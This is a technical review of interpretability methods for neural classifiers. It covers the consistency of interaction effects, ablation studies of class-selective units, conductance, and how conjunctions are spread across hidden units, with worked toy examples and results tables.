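| Examples on which the combination is salient | Average β with random signs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.56 |

If the signs are random, two examples agree half the time, which gives β = 1, and otherwise β is 0.5, so the average is 0.75. For larger k, where k is the number of examples with a salient effect, the average is close to 0.5 + 0.4/√k. Li and Zhang had only 20 labelled birds, so a combination that was salient on a fifth of them or fewer had a k of at most four. Random signs would give such combinations an average β of at least 0.69.

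Suppose there are 50 faces with nine parts each and 40 salient combinations per face. Suppose also that 100 combinations account for 70% of the 2,000 salient effects in equal shares, and that the other combinations share the rest as evenly as possible. By a rough calculation, the weighted average would be about 0.68 if the signs were random. An average above 0.8 is still better than this chance level, but by much less than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

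The chance level is higher if most effects have the same sign. If 80% of all salient effects were positive, assigning the signs at random would give a weighted average of at least 0.8. Positive effects probably outnumber negative ones, because the effects on a correctly classified example usually have to add up to a high score for the correct class.

### Consistent effects in an untrained network

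Random signs are also the wrong comparison for many inputs, because the formula for the interaction effect masks every feature outside the combination. Two examples with the same values for the features in the combination therefore get the same effect, even if the network's weights are random.

In the four-input example, the inputs are 0 or 1 and the baseline is 0, so a combination has the same effect on every example where all its features are on, and no effect on the others. Every combination with a salient effect therefore has a β of 1, whatever the network's weights are.

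Something similar applies to the tic-tac-toe results. Li and Zhang analysed only games that X won with the middle row, so the three squares of that row had the same values in every example. With a fixed baseline, these squares and their combinations would have the same effects in every example, whatever the network. These fixed values do not determine all of the results, because Li and Zhang also extracted OR-type effects, which depend on features outside the combination.

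Faces and wifi signals vary more, so β can be lower for them. But examples of a class still tend to resemble each other, and a smooth function gives similar effects to similar inputs. Measuring β in an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the consistency comes from this resemblance. Li and Zhang gave a random baseline for transfer between networks but not for β.

### Noise and shortcuts

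The best evidence that β reflects training comes from an experiment with random labels. Li and Zhang randomly labelled different proportions of the wifi training examples and trained a new network for each proportion. As the proportion increased, the weighted average of β fell, and a list of common combinations covered fewer of the combinations that were salient on each example. The inputs did not change, so similarity between them cannot explain these results. A likely reason is that a network has to memorise wrongly labelled examples one by one, which makes its output change sharply between similar inputs.

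Adding noise to the inputs had a similar effect. Li and Zhang replaced each wifi example x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ is between 0 and 1. Both β and the coverage of the list fell as δ increased. This result is weaker evidence about training, because noise also makes the examples less alike.

Hidden units can learn something useful even when β for the output is low. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) found that the layers of networks trained on wrong labels still contain features that generalise to new examples, even when the networks underuse them. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong, so such networks are not unusual.

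Li and Zhang's third test case was a shortcut. They made every bird blue and every background image red, so colour alone was enough to tell the classes apart. All three networks trained on these images reached 100% accuracy. Li and Zhang measured κ, the share of the total absolute effect that comes from combinations of several parts. κ was usually low, which suggests that the networks mostly added up evidence from separate parts.

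β would not necessarily reveal such a shortcut. If blue in any part of an image raises the "bird" score, each part has a consistently positive effect and gets a β of 1. Noise lowers β because it makes the effects inconsistent, but a shortcut can be perfectly consistent. It therefore helps to report κ as well, and to check which property of the features produces the effect.

### Comparing effects between classes

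β uses examples from only one class, so it cannot show whether a combination separates that class from the others. Suppose we add two inputs to the four-input example, x5 and x6, which are each on half the time and have nothing to do with the class. The output becomes

2P + 2Q − 1 + ½·ReLU(x5 + x6 − 1)

The classifier still makes no errors, because its highest output for class 0 is −0.5. With a baseline of 0, x5 and x6 have a joint effect of +0.5 whenever both are on, so their β is 1. But both are on in a quarter of the examples in each class, so they raise the class 1 score equally often and by the same amount in both classes.

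The following procedure detects this:

1. Choose one class and use its log-odds as the output for every example, including those from other classes.
2. Record each combination's effect on every example.
3. Compare the effects on the chosen class with those on the other classes, for example by their means or by AUC.

| Combination | β within class 1 | Mean effect on class 1 | Mean effect on class 0 | AUC |
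|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.79 |
| x5, x6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

This test requires the same class score for all examples. Li and Zhang's output is the log-odds of the correct class, which reverses its sign between the two classes here. With that output, x5 and x6 would have an effect of +0.5 on class 1 examples and −0.5 on class 0 examples, and their AUC would rise to 0.72 even though they carry no information about the class.

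A permutation test gives the chance level of the AUC. For β, the test shuffles only the signs of the salient effects and leaves unchanged which combinations are salient on which examples. The shuffled values then reflect both the chance agreement for rare combinations and any overall excess of positive effects. In the six-input example, all the effects of non-empty combinations are positive, so β stays at 1 after every shuffle, and a β of 1 is not evidence in this example that the signs depend on the combination.

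A result that passes these tests can still come from similar inputs, so the comparison with an untrained network remains necessary.

### The baseline can reverse the sign

A baseline of 0.5 hides the joint effect of x1 and x2 when both are on, as it did for P. It can also reverse the effect's sign. On the class 1 patterns where only one of the two is on (0111 and 1011), this baseline gives a joint effect of −1 on the four-input classifier's output, whereas a baseline of 0 always gives +2 or 0.

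β is 1 with either baseline. But the combination seems to favour class 1 with a baseline of 0 and to count against it with a baseline of 0.5. This matters for Li and Zhang's results because their baseline was usually the mean.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) shows that an interaction effect depends on the distribution used to fill in the masked features. Drawing their values conditionally on the remaining features avoids unrealistic inputs, but then the effect also reflects correlations in the data. A claim that a combination favours a class should therefore specify the distribution, and it is more convincing if the effect keeps the same sign under several reasonable choices.

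### Later results and remaining doubts

Li and Zhang say they cannot prove that networks learn transferable combinations, and that such a proof may not exist. They also find it hard to call interaction effects an essential explanation of a network, partly because it is still unclear how to distinguish memorised patterns from reasoning.

Later work from the same group has focused on whether effects recur in other networks. Chen and colleagues argue that combinations found in only one network may have no clear meaning. A combination with a β of 1 consistently affects its network's output, but it can still be specific to that network.

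In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) extended the tests to language models with up to 14 billion parameters. An average example had between 10 and 79 salient effects, depending on the model. A list of 100 combinations covered 83% of the salient combinations on faces and 69% on motorbikes. They counted a combination as shared between networks only if its effect had the same sign in both, which corrects one weakness of the 2023 comparison. They did not report β.

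Zhang and colleagues tested which effects generalise by training two image classifiers with the same design on separate halves of a dataset. They measured how much of one network's total effect came from combinations that were also salient, with the same sign, in the other. This share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones. It was above 70% for single image patches but about 33% for combinations of six patches. A large combination that lowers a class's score therefore needs stronger evidence than a pair that raises it.

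To explain the difference between small and large combinations, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that generalisable effects come mostly from small combinations, while noise produces effects mainly for medium-sized ones because there are more of them. For example, ten features form 252 combinations of five but only 45 pairs.

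When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks, the new effects did peak at medium sizes. Overfitting during training produced a similar peak. But they warn that this is only a general trend and cannot show whether any particular combination will generalise.

Other researchers have done little to test the group's results directly. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes many of the findings without checking them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) raises a related problem for transfer between models, though it does not discuss β. It proves that if the true rule contains at least one interaction, accurate models of different types will disagree about the importance of features, even with more data or better training. Li and Zhang compared only neural networks, so some of the agreement they found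 may come from what these networks have in common rather than from the task.

All of these experiments measured effects on a network's output. Zhang and colleagues stress that the whole network encodes the interactions and that their work does not locate these in particular neurons. If one instead computes the effects on a hidden unit's activation, β shows whether a combination consistently raises or lowers that activation, but the later layers determine whether the change favours the class.

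## Whether class-selective units matter to the classifier

To test whether a unit that fires almost only on one class helps the classifier recognise that class, researchers ablate the unit, or switch it off, and see how the classifier's output changes. The results of these experiments have seemed to conflict, partly because they can depend on several choices about how to do the ablation.

### How ablation works

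Ablating a unit fixes its activation at one value for every input and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For a convolutional unit, every position in the activation map takes that value.

If we fix P at zero in the four-input classifier, the output becomes 2Q − 1, and the classifier misclassifies three of the 16 patterns (1100, 1101 and 1110). Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 81%. All three errors are in class 1, so accuracy on that class falls further, to 57%, while accuracy on class 0 stays at 100%.

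The replacement value matters too. Zero is the most common choice, and the main alternative is the unit's mean activation over a dataset. The table compares the two for three versions of the classifier, none of which makes errors before the ablation. B is an extra unit whose activation is 1 on every input.

| Output | Ablated unit | Errors when set to zero | Errors when set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
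| 2P + 2Q − 1 | P (mean ¼) | 3 | 3 |
| 4P + 4Q − ½ | P (mean ¼) | 3 | 9 |
| 2P + 2Q + B − 2 | B (mean 1) | 6 | 0 |

P is zero on 12 of the 16 patterns and never takes the value ¼. In the second version, a value of ¼ would be enough to put every pattern in class 1. B's activation is constant, so it carries no information about the input. Setting B to zero harms classification only because that constant acts as part of the output's bias.

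Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also used zero, although setting units to their means did slightly less damage in a few of their networks.

Another choice is how many units to remove at once. Suppose the network contains a copy of P, called P′, and the output is 2P + 2P′ + 2Q − 1. Both copies have a selectivity index of 1. Removing either one causes no errors, because the other still detects x1 AND x2, but removing both causes three errors. A unit can therefore contribute to the output even if removing it changes no decisions. Measuring the output would reveal this, since removing P lowers the output for 1100 from 3 to 1. Researchers also use cumulative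 ablation, which removes units one after another in a chosen order and tracks accuracy.

Unselective units can matter more than selective ones. For example, on binary inputs P equals U + N − 1, where U = ReLU(x1 + x2) and N = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is a new unit that fires when x1 and x2 are both off. We can therefore replace P with U and N, and Q with a similar pair, without changing any output. The selectivity index is only 0.36 for U and 0.40 for N, but removing U causes six errors, twice as many as removing P did in the original network.

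### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity index with how much the loss on test images increased when they removed the unit. They tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet.

For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. For CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information gave similar results.

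Most of the negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. This may be because useful early units detect edges or textures that occur in many classes. These units have a low selectivity index, but every later layer receives their information.

Morcos and colleagues also linked reliance on single units to memorisation. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under cumulative ablation than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which lowers selectivity, also made networks more robust to ablation. They therefore suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, but these were correlations between networks that could also differ in other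 ways.

Morcos and colleagues' experiments with dropout help explain why ablating a single unit often has so little effect. Dropout randomly switches off a share of the units at each training step. Networks trained with it lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share switched off in training. After that, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than the others. The researchers point out that copying information into several units, as with P and P′, can make a network robust to dropout.

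### Large effects on single classes

An average over hundreds of classes can hide a large effect on one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked for such effects in image classifiers.

One unit in a classifier of 365 scene types responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Another unit responded to waterfalls, and removing it lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Each class had the same number of test images, so a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or 0.14 points.

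More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lower some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed. The largest of 365 per-class changes will often look big by chance, so these drops need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one of the resulting mixtures of units, and reversed the rotation. Removing a mixture usually lowered the worst-affected class's accuracy less than removing a real unit did. The units therefore have more class-specific effects than arbitrary directions in the same layer.

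They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that selective units tended to matter less for overall accuracy, but found that removing them tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that the correlation between selectivity and this damage was significant but fairly weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, while many others were unimportant.

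Selectivity may predict which class a unit affects better than it predicts the size of the effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On units from two new networks, the model was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. At that accuracy, the class that activates a unit most is still an unreliable guide to the class that depends on it.

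### Small groups of units that a class depends on

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this work to groups of units. They used a VGG-16 scene classifier, which has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on separate images. Using separate images rules out the possibility that the units were chosen only because they happened to matter for the test images.

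Their measure was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images of the class and to all other images, so guessing scores 50%.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

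If the classifier rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, these figures mean it recognised about 63% of ski resorts before the ablation and about 7% afterwards. The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues chose units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by their selectivity, so their results do not contradict those of Morcos and colleagues. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in many other scenes. Units that were important for many classes also matched named concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. A classifier can therefore recognize a class from a combination of shared features, even if no unit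 is selective for that class.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all. Several units sometimes represented the same feature, which made the network more robust to damage.

### Comparing units within a layer

Layers differ both in how selective their units are and in how much damage ablation does. Combining them can therefore reverse a relationship that holds within each layer, an effect called Simpson's paradox. These invented figures show how:

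| Unit | Mutual information with the class (bits) | Accuracy lost when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first unit | 0.1 | 4 |
| Layer 1, second unit | 0.2 | 6 |
| Layer 2, first unit | 0.6 | 1 |
| Layer 2, second unit | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative unit matters more. Over all four units, however, the rank correlation is −0.6.

Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in fully connected networks. They trained 35 or 50 networks for each setting on handwritten digits, images of clothing or CIFAR-10. They ranked the units by mutual information and by KL selectivity, which is the largest difference between a unit's response to any one class and its overall response. Then they removed units cumulatively, starting from either end of the ranking.

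When all the units of a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing units at random. Most of the least informative units were in the first layer, so removing them deprived the second layer of general features it needed. When the units in each layer were ranked separately, removing the most informative ones generally did the most damage, as expected.

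The deeper layers also contained many redundant units. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before the network could no longer classify. Ablating one unit at a time in such a layer would make nearly every unit look unimportant.

Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, observed a sharp change between early and late layers that may explain this redundancy. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, most units in the first two layers fired on some examples of several classes. In later layers, each unit fired on either almost all or almost none of the examples of each class.

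To measure this change, Davel and colleagues recorded which units in a layer were on and which were off for each example. They calculated how varied these patterns were within a class, using a score called perplexity. Perplexity is 1 if every example of a class gives the same pattern, and equals the number of examples if each gives a different one. With about 1,000 test examples per class, it was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the last ones. In networks that were deep and wide enough, most of the drop happened over a few layers, and the layers after that mostly passed on the same information.

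Four on-off units are enough to give ten classes different patterns, so a layer of 100 units that all respond to whole classes will usually contain far more information about the class than the classifier needs. Removing a very selective unit from a late layer like this may therefore have little effect on the classifier's accuracy.

Simpson's paradox does not fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, who also checked each layer of their convolutional networks and found no positive relationship in any of the layers. Batch normalization could account for some of the difference. Morcos and colleagues generally used it, and Amjad and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in their own networks when they trained them with it.

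### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, or whether it would have done better with less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding selectivity to the loss that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity index

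A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that large layers did not dominate the average. The output layer was exempt, because its units have to be selective for their classes. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and images | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
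| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

An index of 0.35 means that a unit's mean activation on its top class is about twice its mean on the other classes, while an index of 0.12 means it is only 27% higher. Networks can evidently classify well by combining many units that each favour a class only slightly.

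Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested. With the strongest reward, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. At a reward that already harmed accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs, which suggests that they had not become selective by rarely firing.

A network could satisfy the penalty without changing what it represents. It might move the selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, or lower the index by adding a constant to every activation and subtracting it in the next layer. Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores both kinds of change. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the penalty did more than rearrange or shift the activations. The comparison does not show how much of the fall in the index came from rearranging and shifting.

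They also searched each layer for the mixture of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty increased, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Information about single classes therefore remained easy to extract near the output.

These experiments show that a network can do without highly selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. The four-input classifier depends on P, even though a network built from U and N computes the same outputs with much less selective units. Selectivity also affects robustness, which accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure. In a follow-up study, Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural image corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

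### Selectivity early in training

To explore why networks learn selective units they may not need, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images. They divided the layers into four modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the first three but stayed high in the last.

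At different points in training, they removed the units of one module step by step, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In two of the first three modules, removing selective units did clearly more damage in early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the third.

Removing units at random did more damage than removing selective ones in all three modules at every epoch. Selective units matter most in the early epochs, but even then they matter less than the average unit. Removing selective units did more damage than random removal only in the last module.

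Ranadive and colleagues also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, starting at different points in training. Networks with a strong penalty (α = −20) from the beginning stayed less accurate than ordinary networks throughout training. When the same penalty started at the end of the first epoch or later, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones. When it was applied only in the first few epochs, the networks took 20 or more epochs to recover after it was removed. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference whenever it started, which fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that a moderate reduction in selectivity is harmless.

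Early in training, the activations in the first module were also very similar to those near the output. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is close to linear at this stage and that later layers use selective units in earlier layers as crude shortcuts. They leave open how these units help the rest of training. The strong penalty might also disrupt the first epoch for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Applying an equally strong penalty that does not target selectivity in that epoch would help test this.

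### Measuring a unit's contribution to one prediction

Conductance is a way to measure a unit's contribution without removing it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it using a baseline input, such as a black image, and a gradual change from this baseline to the real input. At each step, they multiply the change in the unit's activation by the rate at which the output responds to that activation. The conductance is the total over all steps:

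conductance of unit h = sum over small steps of (∂F/∂h) × (change in h)

where F is the output. In the limit of very small steps, the conductances of all the units in a layer add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

As an example of redundancy, suppose a later layer caps P + P′ at 1, so the output is 2·min(P + P′, 1) + 2Q − 1. Changing the input from the baseline 0000 to 1100 raises the output from −1 to 1.

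| Measure | P | P′ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal influence (average gradient along the path) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Fall in output when the unit alone is set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing P or P′ alone has no effect, because the other keeps the sum at its limit. A small change in either unit also makes no difference at the final input, so the gradient there is zero. Conductance divides the increase of 2 equally between P and P′, because both were rising before the sum reached its limit. Internal influence does not account for whether a unit's activation changes, so it gives the highest score to Q, which is inactive throughout.

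Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these measures with how much single ablations lowered the score for the predicted class on 100 ImageNet images.

| Measure | Correlation with the effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

As they point out, this comparison favours gradient × activation, because removing one unit is much like measuring a gradient. How strongly a unit fires on an image barely predicts the effect of removing it. This matters to the dispute over selectivity because a selectivity index uses only activations.

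Removing a few units with high conductance, on average 3.7 out of 5,484, was enough to change the predicted class of a single image. Removing the ten units with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five of the 100 images. A unit can therefore be critical for one image even if removing it barely changes accuracy over a whole dataset.

Another approach is to vary a unit's activation instead of switching it off. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) did this for all 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. They used an image generator to turn each altered set of activations into an image, then ran the classifier on that image. They counted a unit as relevant to a class if varying it changed the average predicted probability of the class by more than 0.15.

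In a test on five dog breeds, some units were relevant to only one breed and a few to several, but none was relevant to the Border Collie. One unit that affected most of the other breeds seemed to encode features such as colour or snout length, and varying it could change the predicted breed.

This test is less direct than ablation. The new image can differ from the original in ways that affect many units, so the change in the prediction may not come from the chosen unit alone. Wehrheim and colleagues also used only generated images, which are less diverse than real ones.

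### Which disagreements remain

The disagreement over whether selective units matter to single classes comes mostly from the choice of measure. When Zhou and colleagues measured overall accuracy, they got the same result as Morcos and colleagues. The remaining dispute is whether a correlation of about 0.22 between selectivity and the damage to the worst-affected class is strong enough to make selectivity a useful guide to a unit's importance.

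The relationship within a layer is harder to settle. Amjad and colleagues found that more informative units generally mattered more, while Ranadive and colleagues found that more selective units mattered less in most of ResNet-50. Both groups removed units cumulatively, so the difference does not come from single-unit ablations missing the effect of redundant units. It may come from the type of network, the training method or how each study scored units. Ranadive and colleagues' modules also each contained several layers, so their result could still partly reflect the effect of combining layers.

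Class selectivity may also be the wrong property to test. Morcos and colleagues did not measure how selective units were for features such as edges at a particular angle. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units that were highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. A unit that detects a conjunction shared by many classes could likewise be essential even if its class selectivity index is low. None of these experiments ranked units by how well a conjunction described them.

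Leavitt and Morcos propose a stricter test in their position paper. If the classifier depends on units that detect a feature, removing one of them should lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, and removing a more selective unit should lower it more. The test then compares this drop with the drop from removing the mixture of units that best represents the same feature. If removing the mixture lowers accuracy more, the classifier relies more on the feature's representation across units than on any single detector. Zhou and colleagues' rotation experiment was a partial version of this test, but it used random mixtures rather than ones chosen to represent a feature. The feature could also be a conjunction, with inputs that satisfy only part of it as a control.

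## When a conjunction is spread over several units

A group of hidden units can represent a conjunction that no single unit in the group detects. Scoring units one at a time can then make a layer look almost uninformative about a class that it separates perfectly. Scoring the whole group avoids this mistake, but it can find conjunctions that the hidden layer did not help form.

### Four weak units that separate the classes

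The rule (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) does not need P and Q. These four units can replace them:

- J = ReLU(x1 + x3)
- K = ReLU(x2 + x4)
- L = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)
- M = ReLU(x3 + x4 − x1 − x2)

Every unit has inputs from both clauses. J + K is the number of inputs that are on, and L + M is the absolute difference between x1 + x2 and x3 + x4. Adding the sum of two numbers to their absolute difference gives twice the larger number, so

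J + K + L + M = 2 × (the larger of x1 + x2 and x3 + x4)

This total is 4 when at least one clause holds, and 0 or 2 otherwise. A classifier with the output J + K + L + M − 3 therefore makes no errors.

| Unit or group | Precision | Recall | AUC | Mutual information | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J or K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| L or M | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
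| J + K + L + M (firing = above 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

No three of the units can separate the classes, so even L is necessary, although it has an AUC of 0.62 and provides only 0.09 bits of information about the class. Without L, the patterns 1100 and 0110 produce the same activations, but only 1100 is in class 1. Without J, the same happens to 1111 and 0101. By symmetry, K and M are also necessary.

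The selectivity index fails even for the group's total. It is only 0.38, although the classes don't overlap, because it compares only the class means (4 and 1.78).

The same problem appears in a milder form in the trained networks of Adler and colleagues, where up to six units shared a clause and one unit was used for four clauses.

### Scoring a weighted sum

The simplest group score is the AUC of a weighted sum of the units' activations. One fits the weights to labelled examples, for instance by logistic regression, and computes the AUC on separate examples. This is because a weighted sum can usually match even random labels when there are as many units as fitting examples.

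Adding units one at a time shows how widely the layer spreads its information about the class. Here the AUC is 0.79 for J, 0.94 for J + K, 0.97 for J + K + ½L and 1 for all four.

A high AUC for the group also needs a baseline, the AUC of the best weighted sum of the inputs. In the example, counting the active inputs gives an AUC of 0.94, and no other weighted sum does better. The hidden layer contributes the rise from 0.94 to 1.

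This baseline matters even more for a single conjunction. One can read out x1 AND x2 perfectly from the group, since J + K + L − M equals 2(x1 + x2), which is above 3 only when both inputs are on. But one could do this equally well without a hidden layer, because x1 + x2 is already a weighted sum of the inputs. The same is true of every AND of binary inputs. A perfect readout of the class rule is better evidence of what the group represents, because no weighted sum of the inputs achieves it. One should still repeat the test on an untrained layer, since Newgas could read out conjunctions from hidden units with random weights.

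A good readout also doesn't show how later layers will treat the group. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a vector added to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding it at four different strengths steered the model towards four different tasks. In another experiment, two vectors that each worked well for one task steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together.

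### Patterns of active units

Another way to describe a group of units is to list which are on and which are off for a given input. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, call this pattern the input's neural code. They collect the codes that the examples of each class produce and express regularities in them as polynomials that equal zero for every code of the class. For example, in an XOR network with one OR unit and one AND unit, every class 1 input turns the OR unit on and leaves the AND unit off. If h1 is the value of the OR unit and h2 the value of the AND unit, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the polynomials for class 1 are 1 − h1 and h2.

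They then prove that the network assigns an input to a class exactly when all of the class's polynomials are zero for the input's code. The proof takes for granted that inputs from different classes never share a code, which is not always true. The codes of J, K, L and M show why:

| Units that are on | Patterns in class 1 | Patterns in class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| J, K, L | 1100, 1101, 1110 | none |
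| J, K, M | 0011, 0111, 1011 | none |
| J, K | 1111 | 0110, 1001 |
| seven other codes | none | the other seven patterns |

The on/off codes are easy to interpret. For example, J, K and L are all on exactly when x1 AND x2 is true and x3 AND x4 is false. But the code with only J and K on occurs in both classes. The activation strengths distinguish the classes in this case, since J and K are both 2 for 1111 and both 1 for 0110 and 1001, but reducing activations to on and off discards that information.

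Yerrapati and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Images of the same digit tended to produce similar codes. They conclude from the output weights that the classifier does not rely on any single hidden unit. For example, three units make strong positive contributions to the digit 1. Weights alone are limited evidence for this, because a unit's effect also depends on how often and how strongly it fires.

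The number of possible codes is a bigger obstacle. With 80 hidden units there are 2^80 (about 10^24) possible codes, but the dataset has only 60,000 training images. Yerrapati and colleagues prove that the list of codes for a class stops changing once it includes enough examples, but their proof doesn't show how many that is. If nearly every image has its own code, the list fits the training images perfectly but doesn't help with new ones. Codes are more practical in late layers, where Davel and colleagues found that almost all examples of a class turn on the same units.

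### Splitting a unit into parts

When one unit serves several conjunctions, it can help to split the unit and score each part. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this without changing the network's output and without labels:

1. Find the inputs, or parts of images, that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each of them, multiply every weight into the unit by the activation it applies to. The products show which units in the previous layer caused the response.
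3. Cluster these lists of products. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters.
4. Create one subunit per cluster. If a weight matters clearly more to some clusters than to the rest, divide it among those clusters' subunits. Otherwise, divide it equally among all the subunits.

The bias is also divided among the subunits, so they always add up to the original weighted sum.

R fires on the four patterns with exactly three inputs on, and on 1111. Those four are all equally far apart, so any way of pairing them is equally reasonable. If the clustering pairs 1101 with 1110 and 0111 with 1011, R's weighted sum, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2, splits into x1 + x2 − 1 and x3 + x4 − 1. These are the sums inside P and Q, so the split looks like a discovery of the class rule. Pairing 1110 with 1011 instead gives x1 + x3 − 1, the sum inside S, whose conjunction is not in the rule.

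Bağcı and colleagues assume that different concepts reach a unit through clearly different units in the previous layer, and the method works better when this is true. They tested it on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and compared it with other ways of re-expressing the activations, including several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Each method could use up to eight times as many units as the original layer.

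| Units | Similarity of the images that activate a unit most | How well one concept predicts a unit's activation | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The accuracy in the last row is unchanged by design. The other two scores measure how easily a subunit can be described, not how well it separates classes, and a subunit can be easier to describe but worse at separating classes. R has an AUC of 0.86, but the parts x1 + x2 − 1 and x3 + x4 − 1 each have an AUC of 0.79, because each covers only one clause.

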